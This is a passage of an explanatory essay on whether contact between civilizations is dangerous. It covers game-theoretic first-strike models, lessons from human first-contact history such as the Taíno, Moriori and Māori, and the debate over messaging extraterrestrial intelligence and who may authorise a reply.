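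They leave open what prevents attacks, and a newcomer's safety depends on the answer. Strong defenses or a fear of witnesses would also protect a newcomer. But if civilizations survive mainly by hiding well, the existence of many survivors gives a civilization that has just been found no reason to think it is safe.

A large population could make an attack more likely. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, Games, 2026) models several situations from Liu's novels. In one, hiding is the best choice whatever the other side does. In another, every civilization wants a newly discovered one destroyed but would prefer that another civilization attack it, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If each civilization gains v from the target's destruction and an attacker loses c by attacking, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v as the number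 of civilizations grows.

Suppose each civilization would lose a tenth as much by launching an attack as it would gain from the target's destruction. In the standard solution, with two potential attackers, each launches with a probability of 90%. With a hundred, each launches with a probability of only 2.3%, but the chance that at least one does is still about 90%. A civilization could therefore be in grave danger even if each of its neighbors would almost certainly leave it alone. This result assumes that every potential attacker wants the target gone and that nobody punishes the attacker. Where witnesses punish attacks, as Korhonen expects, an attacker loses more by launching, and the chance of an attack falls.

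### What unseen civilizations do to the argument

Korhonen's attacker has to worry about witnesses it hasn't detected. Dam calculates how much that possibility should affect the decision to strike. Of the sixteen works on first strikes Dam examined, ten assume a known set of players. The other six include undetected players, but only in simulations, verbal arguments or games with instant replies. Dam chose the works without a formal selection rule, taking nine about civilizations and seven from research on human conflict, so the count does not describe the wider literature.

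In Dam's model, a civilization V has located a neighbor U and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Time passes in steps, and V wants to survive for as many as possible. Unseen civilizations may attack V, destroy U or help V, and their behavior may depend on what V does. Suppose striking would be V's best choice if none of them acted. Dam proves that striking remains better under every belief V could hold about them only if the chance that at least one acts is no more than

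m / (m + a(n − 1))

Here m is how many more steps V expects to survive by striking than by taking the alternative, if no unseen civilization acts. V has probability a of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and n is the number of steps after the first.

The threshold comes from comparing a known gain with the worst possible loss. Let w be the probability that at least one unseen civilization acts. If none acts, striking gains m steps. If any do, the worst case is that they punish V for striking but would have protected it had it chosen the alternative, so striking loses almost a(n − 1) steps. Striking is still better on average as long as w · a(n − 1) is no greater than (1 − w)m, which gives Dam's formula.

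In Dam's main example, V knows that its neighbor U will attack in every step after the first. V survives an otherwise quiet step with probability 0.9, an attack by U destroys V with probability 0.99, and a strike by V destroys U with probability 0.9. Counting the first step and two later ones, V expects to be alive at the start of 1.91 of the three steps if it does nothing and 2.63 if it strikes. The difference, m, is 0.722, and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

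Over two hundred later steps, m grows only to about 7.3, because ordinary hazards would probably destroy V within about ten steps even without U. But a(n − 1) grows to 179.1, so the threshold falls to 0.039. Even against a civilization certain to be an aggressor, a 4% chance that somebody unseen will act is enough for some belief to favor restraint.

Above the threshold, striking may still be the right choice, but V can no longer justify it from what it knows about U alone. V also needs a view about how unseen civilizations would respond. The same applies to collaborating and to doing nothing, whose thresholds are also below one half. Dam therefore recommends none of the three, except to a civilization that knows every other choice would destroy it.

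The very low figure for two hundred steps also depends on the extreme possibility that an unseen helper could make V almost certain to survive each step. If no unseen civilization would help V, the threshold in this example is about 0.47 whether there are two later steps or two hundred. Distance raises the threshold too. Over six later steps, it is 0.398 if an unseen civilization's reply could land in the first step, but 0.768 if none could land before the fifth.

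Unseen enemies can even make striking safer. Dam describes a strong enemy that can attack only once. If V's strike reveals V to a weak enemy that attacks before the strong one, the strong one is less likely to find V still alive and may choose another target. With Dam's numbers, V expects to be alive at the start of 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

Dam also describes two models that Kwan Hong Tan published in September 2026. In *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian game*, Tan deliberately models only two civilizations. One strikes first when its belief about the other reaches a threshold that depends on the characteristics of the pair. *When does a Dark Forest emerge?* simulates a galaxy that civilizations enter and leave. An attack makes nearby observers more hostile, and a dark forest develops only under some conditions. The simulated attackers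 expect retaliation only from their target, so they ignore the hostility they cause among observers.

### When to strike, hide or make contact

Striking first is most attractive to a civilization that has a reliable weapon, expects an attack, and can fire without revealing itself to others. The most likely target is a civilization that lives on a single planet, close to a stronger one that worries about what its neighbor will become. A distant target is less attractive because the attacker's information is older and the strike can't stop weapons the target has already launched.

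Hiding makes sense for a civilization that is small, unnoticed and able to stay quiet without giving up much. It does not follow that such a civilization should destroy any other it detects. Dam quotes a 2015 paper in which Chao Yu recommends concealment but warns that an attack may reveal the attacker to more advanced observers.

Contact becomes safer when each side can check the other's intentions, when somebody can punish treaty-breakers, or when first strikes usually fail. A costly gesture, such as giving up weapons irreversibly, can show goodwill if a hostile civilization would find it too expensive to imitate. Repeated dealings can also keep the peace. Suppose a civilization answers any attack by fighting forever after. Ou shows that restraint then pays as long as

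ρτ ≤ ln[(g − p)/(g − w)]

where τ is the time for a message and its reply, and ρ is the rate at which a civilization discounts the future. The payoffs in each round are g for attacking a peaceful neighbor, w for mutual restraint (not the probability w above) and p for mutual fighting.

With invented payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is about 0.69. A civilization that discounts the future by 0.1% a year could then keep the peace this way with neighbors up to about 350 light years away. If it discounts by a millionth a year, the range grows to about 350,000 light years, more than the width of the Milky Way. Reaching Andromeda would require a rate below about one seven-millionth a year. The method works only if the victim survives the first attack and can retaliate, so it offers little protection to a civilization on one planet.

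Expanding civilizations that meet between galaxies are in a better position. They can hardly hide, but they are spread too widely for a first strike to destroy them, and their nearest outposts can exchange messages much faster than their home worlds can. They are most vulnerable soon after meeting, while their border galaxies are still thinly settled.

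## What human first-contact history can show

The only first contacts on record are between human societies, so writers look to them for evidence of whether interstellar neighbors would attack. Many conclude that contact would probably ruin humanity. They argue that when societies with very unequal technology met on Earth, the weaker one usually suffered a catastrophe. They also argue that any civilization that reaches humanity will be far ahead of it, and that contact across space would resemble those earlier meetings in whatever made them catastrophic.

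The physicist Stephen Hawking made the argument famous in a 2010 television series. He compared an alien visit to the landing of Columbus, "which didn't turn out well for the native Americans", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking aliens warning*. According to Time's *Cryptids*, Hawking imagined alien nomads who had used up their own planet's resources.

In *The Third Chimpanzee*, Diamond (1992) compared the astronomers who beamed a message into space from the Arecibo radio telescope with Atahualpa, the Inca emperor who described the wealth of his capital to his Spanish captors and gave them guides for the journey. Diamond wrote that humans shoot, cage and dissect chimpanzees, and that explorers regularly shot less technically advanced people and took their land. He concluded that advanced aliens would surely treat humanity the same way.

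The weakest premise is that contact between interstellar civilizations would resemble first contact between human societies. We can test it by asking what caused the harm in each human encounter and whether the same cause could operate between stars.

### Disease and forced labor

Columbus reached Hispaniola, home to many of the Taíno, in December 1492. Estimates of the island's population at the time run from under a hundred thousand to more than a million. A Spanish count in 1514 found about 26,000. Colonists had forced the Taíno to mine gold and grow food for them, and many Taíno died of violence, hunger and overwork. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic arrived in late 1518, too late to explain this decline, though earlier infections may have contributed.

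Across the Americas as a whole, epidemics killed far more people than violence did. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates and put the 1492 population at about 60 million. A century later, it had fallen by roughly 90%. So many farmers died that forest grew back over some 56 million hectares, an area about the size of France.

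Smallpox and measles spread from one population to the other because both populations were human. An alien virus would have to enter human cells and use their chemistry, and the visitors would probably be machines anyway. The nearest counterpart is malicious software, but someone has to design that for its target, whereas smallpox spread without anyone planning it. Forced labor is also an unlikely motive for a civilization whose machines build copies of themselves.

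### Allies and rivals

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. In a chapter of *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (Vakoch, 2014), the anthropologist Douglas Raybeck points to Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. After the Aztecs drove them out in 1520, the Spaniards returned with tens of thousands of Indigenous troops. By then, smallpox had killed much of the city's population and its new emperor. Raybeck also repeats the story that the emperor Moctezuma took Cortés for a god. Many historians reject the story because it first appears in accounts written decades later.

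Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Peru in November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered soon joined the Spaniards. Diamond's comparison leaves this out. Atahualpa's directions were useful to his captors, but many of his enemies could have given them too. Even with so many allies, the Spaniards took until 1572 to destroy the last Inca state.

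Cortés and Pizarro needed local armies because ships could carry few soldiers. An interstellar expedition would start even smaller, but self-replicating probes could build their own forces on arrival. A civilization that could only send radio messages might have more use for human allies. Raybeck expects many nations to seek a monopoly on dealings with aliens, and such a civilization could exploit their rivalries.

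Rivalry among the newcomers can protect the weaker side. The Iroquois Confederacy in North America obtained firearms because the European powers were divided, fought European soldiers to a stalemate, and later played the English and French off against each other. This strategy failed during the American Revolution, when American troops attacked Iroquois villages. A young civilization might be safer with two powerful neighbors than with one, as long as the two remained rivals.

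### Weapons and settlement

The less famous case of the Moriori best supports Hawking's conclusion. They lived on the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometers east of New Zealand, and had kept a law against killing for centuries. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, displaced by wars at home, landed there with muskets. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, met in council and decided to offer to share the islands. The invaders killed roughly 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

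Disease contributed, but the main causes were conquest and slavery. The two peoples had shared ancestors only a few centuries earlier, and the invaders' decisive advantage was a weapon they had bought from Europeans. A modest lead in weapons and a desire for land were enough for conquest, and both could arise between interstellar civilizations.

The Māori numbered between 100,000 and 250,000 when James Cook visited in 1769, according to Raybeck. European traders then sold them muskets, and wars between tribes killed perhaps 20,000 people. In February 1840 chiefs began to sign the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, but the Māori text, which nearly all the chiefs signed, gave it something closer to a right to govern and promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands. Settlers kept coming, and the two sides fought over land until 1872.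 The government confiscated more than a million hectares, and a new land court made it easier to buy much of the rest. By 1896 the Māori population had fallen to about 42,000.

The treaty later helped repair some of the damage. Since 1975 a tribunal has heard claims based on it, and the government has paid compensation in land and money. By 2006 the Māori population had grown to 565,000. But compensation under the treaty required courts that both peoples could use, and civilizations separated by light lag would have no common court. They would also face a much harder translation problem than the one that left the treaty with two meanings.

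Expanding civilizations are settlers by definition, so the comparison with settlers is stronger than the comparison with disease. But the weaker side could be easier to spare than the Māori were. Colonists in New Zealand wanted the land the Māori lived on, whereas a civilization that built a Dyson swarm around the Sun could leave Earth its sunlight and give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. It would have to care enough to do so, because an indifferent civilization would darken the planet as a side effect.

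The musket trade suggests that contact could be dangerous even without settlers, because a civilization can send weapon designs by radio and the recipients may use them on one another.

### Time to adapt

Japan shows that a weaker society can stay independent after contact with a stronger one. When an American fleet under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports, the government could not resist. Within five years it had signed treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Samurai overthrew the government in 1868, and the new one rebuilt the army, industry and schools, and defeated Russia in 1905.

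Raybeck credits Japan's centuries of practice in borrowing from China, its central government, and an inheritance system that left younger sons free to work in industry. Japan was also luckier than the Taíno, because smallpox had been present there for about a thousand years and no Western power tried to settle the country.

Distance could give humanity more time to catch up than Japan had. If a civilization 100 light years away set out as soon as it heard Earth's first radio signals, it would arrive more than 200 years after humanity sent them. Japan went from Perry's arrival to victory over Russia in 52 years, but it could buy its rivals' machines and hire their engineers. Without similar help, humanity might be unable to close a million-year technological gap in two centuries.

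The stronger side's conduct also matters. When Europeans and Australians reached the highlands of New Guinea in the 1930s, contact greatly disrupted local cultures. A group of scholars led by the historian John Heilbron still judged it much more benign than earlier encounters, which they credited to improvements in medical care and colonial administration.

### Control from a distance

Distance weakens a government's control over its colonists and officials, and this cause of harm would probably grow stronger between stars. In 1542 the Spanish Crown issued laws to curb forced labor in its colonies. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and the Crown withdrew a central provision. In 1819 the British administrator Stamford Raffles founded a port at Singapore before he had clear permission from home. According to Raybeck, the eventual answer was no, but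 by then the port was making so much money that Britain kept it.

Letters between these colonies and Europe took months. Orders to an interstellar frontier would take far longer, so a weaker neighbor's fate would depend mostly on the settlers it met.

### Contact through texts alone

Societies have also learned from civilizations they never met. After the Roman Empire collapsed in the west, western Europe lost most of its knowledge of Greek philosophy and science, while Byzantine and Arab scholars continued to study both. In Vakoch's volume, the anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley describe how this learning returned through Arabic translations and commentaries in Spain and Sicily, and through surviving Greek manuscripts. Aristotle's ideas unsettled the Church, and in 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, many of them linked to Aristotle's followers. But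 the ancient Greeks were long dead, so they could not bring disease, take land or demand anything from their readers.

Finney and Bentley doubt that an interstellar message would be as easy to use as Greek writings were for medieval readers, whose culture was closely related to that of the Greeks. They prefer the example of Maya writing. Scholars worked out its numbers and calendar first, which encouraged them to think that the rest was about astronomy too. They thought the carvings on one altar showed a congress of astronomers, but the figures were sixteen kings. The breakthrough came in 1952, when the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov used living Mayan languages to interpret the signs. This method would not be available for an alien message, because nobody on Earth speaks a related language.

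A living sender could design a message for strangers, which the Maya scribes did not do. Such a message might be easier to understand, but the sender could also use it to manipulate its readers.

### Objections from historians and anthropologists

NASA began its first search for alien radio signals on October 12, 1992, exactly 500 years after Columbus landed. In *Imaginative Cosmos*, Charbonneau finds that astronomers embraced this parallel but were uneasy about what it implied.

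The historian Steven Dick belonged to a group that advised NASA on the use of history and recommended studying how ideas pass between cultures in preference to physical encounters. That approach suits a search for radio signals, in which the two sides would never meet. It is less helpful for civilizations that share a frontier, and Dick accepts that studies of cultural contact would become more relevant if physical contact occurred.

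The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, in a chapter of *Astrobiology, History, and Society* (Vakoch, 2013), considers comparisons between human history and direct contact with extraterrestrials likely to be useless. Denning attributes Europe's conquest of the Americas to epidemics, and objects that remarks like Hawking's leave them out. The epidemic explanation is broadly right for the mainland, but the Taíno were dying in great numbers before smallpox arrived. Denning adds that many Indigenous nations survived and remain politically important, so the popular story also exaggerates how completely they were destroyed.

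Denning also cites the former diplomat Michael Michaud's observation that optimists and pessimists each choose the historical cases that support them. In Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), Michaud and eight other critics of sending messages to aliens argue that human altruism has rarely extended to other species, such as dolphins and chimpanzees. They expect aliens to intervene because humanity looks like a threat, and think a desire for territory or resources is less likely, which would make Columbus a poor guide to alien motives.

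In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for alien signals, asked four scholars of Indigenous studies what its scientists should know about contact. In their reply, *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (Atalay, Lempert and colleagues, 2021), they reject the idea that a whole society can be more advanced than another. They argue that a civilization that excels at sending signals or crossing space need not excel at anything else. This is a good reason not to expect wisdom or kindness from powerful aliens, though it does not make their weapons less dangerous.

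Hawking and Diamond put humanity in the place of the people whom Europeans found. Atalay and colleagues also reverse these roles. In their statement, they treat the searchers as the ones seeking contact, and ask them to explain how they would avoid harming whoever they find and to recognize a right to refuse contact. Listening to a signal can hardly harm its sender, so the request applies more strongly to those who send messages or probes. It would matter most if humanity's descendants expanded and met a weaker civilization. The statement's reception was mixed at best. Kim TallBear, a co-author, said in Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022) that some of the SETI researchers talked among themselves while the scholars were speaking.

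### How much the record should change anyone's mind

Famous cases are a biased sample, because disasters are more memorable. If ruinous contacts are four times as likely to become famous as harmless ones, 80% of famous contacts would be ruinous even if only half of all contacts were. Less dramatic encounters include the Norse settlement in Newfoundland about a thousand years ago. The settlers had iron weapons but soon left, perhaps partly because of fighting with the inhabitants. In much of Africa, malaria killed so many Europeans that they rarely settled the interior before the late nineteenth century. The best-known disasters are also not independent, because the same empire, carrying the same diseases, reached the Taíno, Mexico and Peru within forty years.

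Both sides in every case were human. Some of the harm was possible because they caught the same diseases and wanted the same land, but they could also learn each other's languages, intermarry and appeal to a shared religion or law. Comparisons with chimpanzees avoid the problem of shared species, but chimpanzees cannot negotiate or threaten retaliation. Except for the transmission of texts, all of the human encounters involved people living close together, often for generations.

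Two mature expanding civilizations may both be near the limits of technology, so a meeting of two expanding empires may be a better comparison than Columbus's arrival in the Americas. Russia and China fought over a fort on the Amur River in the 1680s, then agreed on a border in the Treaty of Nerchinsk in 1689. They negotiated through Jesuit interpreters and wrote the official text in Latin, a language foreign to both. The border lasted until 1858, when Russia took land north of the river from a weakened China. A single case is weak evidence, but this one shows that expanding powers can settle a border without a full-scale war, and that the settlement may fail when the balance of power changes.

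The historical record is strong evidence that a more powerful society can destroy a weaker one that poses no threat and offers to share, as happened to the Moriori, but much weaker evidence about how often this would happen between interstellar civilizations. If someone puts the chance that contact would be ruinous at 20%, and thinks the record is twice as likely if such contacts are usually ruinous as if they are not, they should raise their estimate to 33%. To justify Diamond's "surely", the record would have to be far more one-sided, or the encounters in it much more like those between stars.

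## Should humanity send messages to other civilizations?

People who expect contact to be ruinous usually want humanity to keep quiet, but several groups have already sent messages to other stars. Researchers call this messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), as distinct from the much larger effort to listen. The signals are too weak to matter between galaxies, where Hanson and colleagues expect expanding civilizations to meet, but they could matter if the Milky Way contains quieter civilizations that we have not detected.

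### What humanity has sent

In 1962 Soviet engineers sent three words in Morse code toward Venus. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) counts this as the first message, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) describes it as a radar test and not strictly an attempt at communication.

The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent the best-known message on November 16, 1974, during a ceremony to mark an upgrade. Its 1,679 bits form simple pictures of the telescope, the solar system, DNA and a human figure. The target, the star cluster M13, is about 22,000 light years away. *Colloquium* (2026), a history of radio astronomy at Arecibo, treats the message as more a demonstration than an attempt to reach anyone.

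Between 1999 and 2003, the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev and several colleagues used a planetary radar near Evpatoria, in Crimea, to send three much longer messages to Sun-like stars closer to Earth. Other groups later sent messages too.

| Message | Sent | Target | Distance (light years) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1974 | Star cluster M13 | 22,000 | In about 22,000 years |
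| Cosmic Call 1 | 1999 | 4 stars | 52–71 | 2051–2069 |
| Teen Age Message | 2001 | 6 stars | 46–69 | 2047–2070 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 2003 | 5 stars | 33–46 | 2036–2049 |
| A Message From Earth | 2008 | Gliese 581 | 20 | 2029 |
| RuBisCo Stars | 2009 | 3 stars | 12.5–30 | 2022–2039 |
| Sónar Calling GJ273b | 2017 and 2018 | GJ 273 | 12.4 | From 2030 |

*Speaking Out to Outer Space* counts 14 systematic messages between 1962 and 2018. Not all the senders were scientists; in 2008 a tortilla chip maker beamed an advertisement into space.

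METI International, a nonprofit led by the psychologist Douglas Vakoch, sent the message to GJ 273, a red dwarf with a planet that might be habitable. According to GeekWire, the group used a 32-meter antenna in Tromsø, Norway, on three days in October 2017. The message contained prime numbers and short pieces of music. Vakoch told Scientific American that its main purpose was to lay a foundation for future efforts. ZME Science reported that METI International later planned to send a message on October 4, 2022, to TRAPPIST-1, a star 39 light years away with seven planets. According to *New message to aliens will reflect on Earth in danger*, it was to include the periodic table and more music, and Vakoch thought the music might be the part most likely to make aliens ask for more.

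Only a few messages from Earth have reached their targets so far. Japanese astronomers sent one to the star Altair in 1983. It arrived in 2000, so a prompt reply could have reached Earth in 2017, but nobody has reported one.

Most of the messages would be hard to read. Zaitsev, in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, estimates that the Evpatoria radar can deliver 60 bits a second to a listener 70 light years away whose antenna has an effective area of a million square meters, larger than any on Earth. The rate falls with the square of the distance. A listener with that antenna at the nearest of Cosmic Call 1's four targets could barely read the scientific part of the message, which Zaitsev's team sent at 100 bits a second. The team sent the public part at 2,000 bits a second, much too fast to read at any of the targets. Noticing a signal is easier than reading it, but Billingham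 and Benford conclude in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) that listeners at even very nearby stars are very unlikely to detect the messages sent by then.

### What others could already detect

Earth's air has contained free oxygen for more than two billion years, and a large amount of oxygen is hard to explain without life. Anyone in the Milky Way with a good enough telescope has had time to notice it. But oxygen is evidence only of life, not of technology, which radio signals and industrial pollution would reveal.

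*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away a twin of present-day Earth could be and still detect our technology. It assumes the twin has the best instruments that humanity has or plans to build. For radio, this means an hour of observation with the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a group of dishes under construction in South Africa.

| Signal | Greatest distance (light years) | Instrument |
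|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar at Arecibo | 12,000 | SKA, 1 hour |
| Radio commands to distant spacecraft | 65 | SKA, 1 hour |
| Laser link to a spacecraft | 5.9 | Keck II telescope, 10 hours |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mostly from burning fuel | 5.7 | Planned 6-meter space telescope, 300 hours |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 | SKA, 1 hour |
| City lights | 0.036 | Planned 6-meter space telescope, 300 hours |

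The figure for nitrogen dioxide uses the pollution levels of 1980, which were two to three times today's. The figure for phone networks falls just short of the distance to the nearest star and may be too high, since the paper's formula gives only 0.8 light years for a signal spread over 20 megahertz, the greatest width it mentions. So none of the ordinary leakage in the table would reveal us to a twin of Earth orbiting another star. The strongest radio signals reach much farther but are narrow beams. Arecibo's radar lit up only about a twenty-millionth of the sky at a time, though the pulses it sent before the telescope collapsed in 2020 are still travelling.

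Spacecraft commands are weaker than radar pulses but much more frequent. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, mapped 20 years of transmissions from NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that control distant probes. The beams covered about 15% of the sky, mostly near the plane in which the planets orbit. Aliens who listened while they saw Earth and Mars line up would have had a 77% chance of being in the path of a transmission. For aliens listening from a random place at a random time, the chance was about two in a million.

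Fan and colleagues put the range of a typical transmission at 23 light years, not 65, partly because they assume a less sensitive receiver. Both papers use the same formula:

d = √[ P/(4πkN) · √(τ/B) ]

where P is the effective power (what a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it shone in every direction), N the receiver's noise, k how far the signal must stand out from that noise, τ the listening time and B the signal's bandwidth. Sheikh and colleagues take P to be about one gigawatt. The transmitter power and antenna figures that Fan and colleagues use give about 420 gigawatts. With that power, the SKA could detect a signal one kilohertz wide from about 100 light years away, and a purer tone from much farther.

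By a similar calculation, the 2017 message to GJ 273 had an effective power of roughly 130 gigawatts. NASA's 70-meter antennas routinely use about three times as much to send commands to spacecraft.

### Whether silence still protects anyone

In *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007), Zaitsev argues that hiding is pointless. Powerful military radars in the United States and Russia have swept the sky day and night since the 1960s, so he concludes that an aggressive civilization either has found us already or soon will. He therefore rejects the claim that aimed messages are the real danger, and suggests using the radars at Arecibo and Goldstone, California, to send more.

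The physicist and novelist David Brin calls the argument that radio leakage has already revealed humanity the "barn door" excuse. He replies that leakage fades into noise within a few light years, while a deliberate beam can be far brighter. John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, makes the same point in *Reviewing METI* (2016). *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) says critics ask why humanity should take the risk when it has not yet revealed itself.

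The critics are right about leakage if the listeners have receivers like ours. But detection range grows with the square root of the receiver's sensitivity, so a civilization with receivers 10,000 times more sensitive than the SKA could pick up phone networks from 100 times as far away. A message also cannot overtake the leakage that left before it. A message therefore reveals most to civilizations with receivers close to our own level, which are also the least likely to be able to attack across light years. A more advanced civilization could probably detect us without a message, though a message could attract its attention if it weren't already looking in our direction.

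The critics' comparison also fits possible future messages better than past ones. In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012), Haqq-Misra and colleagues find that messages so far have been brief and much weaker than astronomical and military radar. Anyone who wants to forbid messages of that strength but allow radar needs a reason, such as radar's usefulness on Earth whether or not aliens exist. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that the benefits of radio communication on Earth probably outweigh the danger of detection, but they cannot reach a verdict on large, sustained messaging programs.

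### Whether somebody has to speak first

Zaitsev writes that searching for signals makes no sense if every civilization only listens. Critics answer that astronomers can also look for unintended signs of technology, such as waste heat from a Dyson swarm. They add that an older civilization has the resources to build a powerful beacon and knows more about the dangers, so the youngest civilization has the least reason to transmit first.

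Vakoch suggests that older civilizations may have noticed us and be waiting for a sign that we want to talk. Sending a message would test that hypothesis, but only weakly, because a lack of reply could also mean that nobody lives there, nobody was listening or the signal was too faint. A reply would be decisive, but by then the sender would already have exposed everyone on Earth to whatever followed.

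Supporters also hope to gain knowledge, since a civilization that has survived longer than ours might explain how it did so. Listeners could gain the same knowledge from a signal already on its way, without revealing anything. Sending has an extra benefit only if some civilizations reply to messages but never send the first one.

### An act nobody can take back

Nobody can take back a message after sending it. If someone near GJ 273 answered with a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, it could hit Earth 26 years after the message was sent. The same exchange with the farthest target of Cosmic Call 1 would take about 149 years. Messages to the nearest stars could therefore bring an attack before humanity becomes hard to wipe out. Sandberg thinks reaching that point could take up to two centuries from humanity's first radio signals.

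This is a good argument for waiting, because a delay matters little when every exchange takes decades anyway, and the stars will still be there. It is a weaker argument for permanent silence, since humanity's descendants could hardly hide once they began to expand.

After the Arecibo message, the astronomer Martin Ryle, a Nobel laureate, called for a ban on further messages. In February 2015 Brin, Elon Musk and more than twenty others signed a statement asking for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another. They argued that a few people with access to powerful transmitters should not decide for everybody. *The Search for Technosignatures* adds that senders cannot take responsibility for consequences that may arrive hundreds or thousands of years later. Defenders of messaging can reply that nobody asked the world's permission to use radar either, and that no institution could give it.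 That reply shows that the demand is hard to meet, but it doesn't give senders the authority to act for everyone.

### Putting a value on contact

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman sorted the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful. Humanity could benefit from merely discovering other life, from cooperating with it, or even from defeating hostile aliens. Contact could make no difference if the aliens were undetectable or indifferent. Aliens could also harm humanity deliberately or by accident, for instance through disease or dangerous information.

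Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deliberate attacker. Selfish aliens would want something from Earth. Universalist aliens would care about everyone's welfare, and might attack because they saw humanity as a threat to others, especially if it was expanding fast. A peaceful message would not reassure them if humanity's behavior contradicted it. Baum and colleagues also advise senders to begin with mathematics and leave out information about human biology, which a hostile reader could exploit. The Arecibo message had already described DNA, and the 2009 message contained the gene sequence for a plant enzyme.

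They assign no probabilities, so their scenarios show what could happen but not whether sending is a good bet. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), by Haqq-Misra, writes the value of sending as

U = p · M − C

where p is the chance that someone detects the message, M the average value of the resulting contact and C the cost of sending. Nobody knows whether M is positive or negative. A small p makes the expected harm small, but it reduces the expected benefit by the same factor. A sender therefore cannot argue both that a message is safe because nobody will hear it and that it is worth sending because somebody might.

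Haqq-Misra goes further and argues that the sign of M is undecidable, by analogy with a theorem in computer science that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If so, a moratorium that lasts until the sign is known would never end. Haqq-Misra describes three remaining policies: assume that contact is harmful and stay silent, assume that it is beneficial and send messages, or search and send in parallel until one of them succeeds. The argument is weaker than it seems, because people can predict what many particular programs will do even though no method works for all of them, and evidence about aliens could similarly change the odds without settling the question. A moratorium can also have purposes other than learning about M, such as giving humanity time to spread out or to agree on who decides.

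### One sender is enough

Even if most people who could send a message decide against it, one optimist can still send one on humanity's behalf. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning groups each estimate the value of an action, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. The decision then depends on whoever makes the most optimistic error.

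In an invented example, sending a message has a true value of −1, and each group's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of groups will wrongly conclude that sending is good. If the true value is −2, only 2.3% will. If n groups judge independently and each has a probability q of making this mistake, the chance that at least one sends a message is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

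| Groups able to send | Someone sends, if each errs 16% of the time | Someone sends, if each errs 2.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% |

A majority vote among the 20 groups in the first case would make the wrong decision only about once in 15,000 times. Without a vote, each group could correct for the number of others by sending only if its estimate exceeded about 1.4, instead of zero, which would keep the overall chance of a mistaken message at 16%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend such adjustments, and suggest that groups share their evidence or defer to a common decision.

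The example overstates the growth if the groups read the same papers and make the same mistakes. It also assumes that one transmission guarantees contact, when a single faint message will probably go unheard. But a group that has sent one message may send another, as METI International did in 2018, and cheaper transmitters will let more groups send messages.

The curse also works in reverse. Suppose a message is truly worth +1, but any of 20 governments can veto it and each judges with the same random error. At least one will block it 97% of the time. If the worldwide consensus that the 2015 signatories asked for meant unanimity, it would prevent nearly all good messages as well as the bad ones. A majority rule avoids both errors, as long as everyone able to send a message obeys it.

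### Who may decide now

The closest thing to an official rule comes from the International Academy of Astronautics, which is independent and cannot enforce it. Since 1989, its SETI Committee has published principles for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A 1995 draft dealt with sending replies, and the academy presented it to the United Nations committee on outer space in 2000, but no treaty followed.

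The committee began a revision in 2022. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rule on replies changed between drafts. An October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 version, an August 2025 draft offered softer wording for discussion, and the September 2025 draft stated plainly that no reply should be sent before international consultations. The International Astronautical Federation reports that the committee approved the text by a very large margin in a vote held in December 2025 and January 2026. The academy announced the text's ratification in June.

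The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the September wording on replies. Researchers who discover a civilization should wait for the outcome of international consultations before they answer it. The consultations should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. A separate agreement is supposed to set the procedure, so for now nobody knows how they would reach a decision. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the declaration does not restrict them.

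In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) calls a reply a decision that belongs to all of humanity and says that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in updating the declaration. But Garrett and colleagues report that they invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses. The declaration reflects the views of specialists in the search, who can hardly represent all of humanity.

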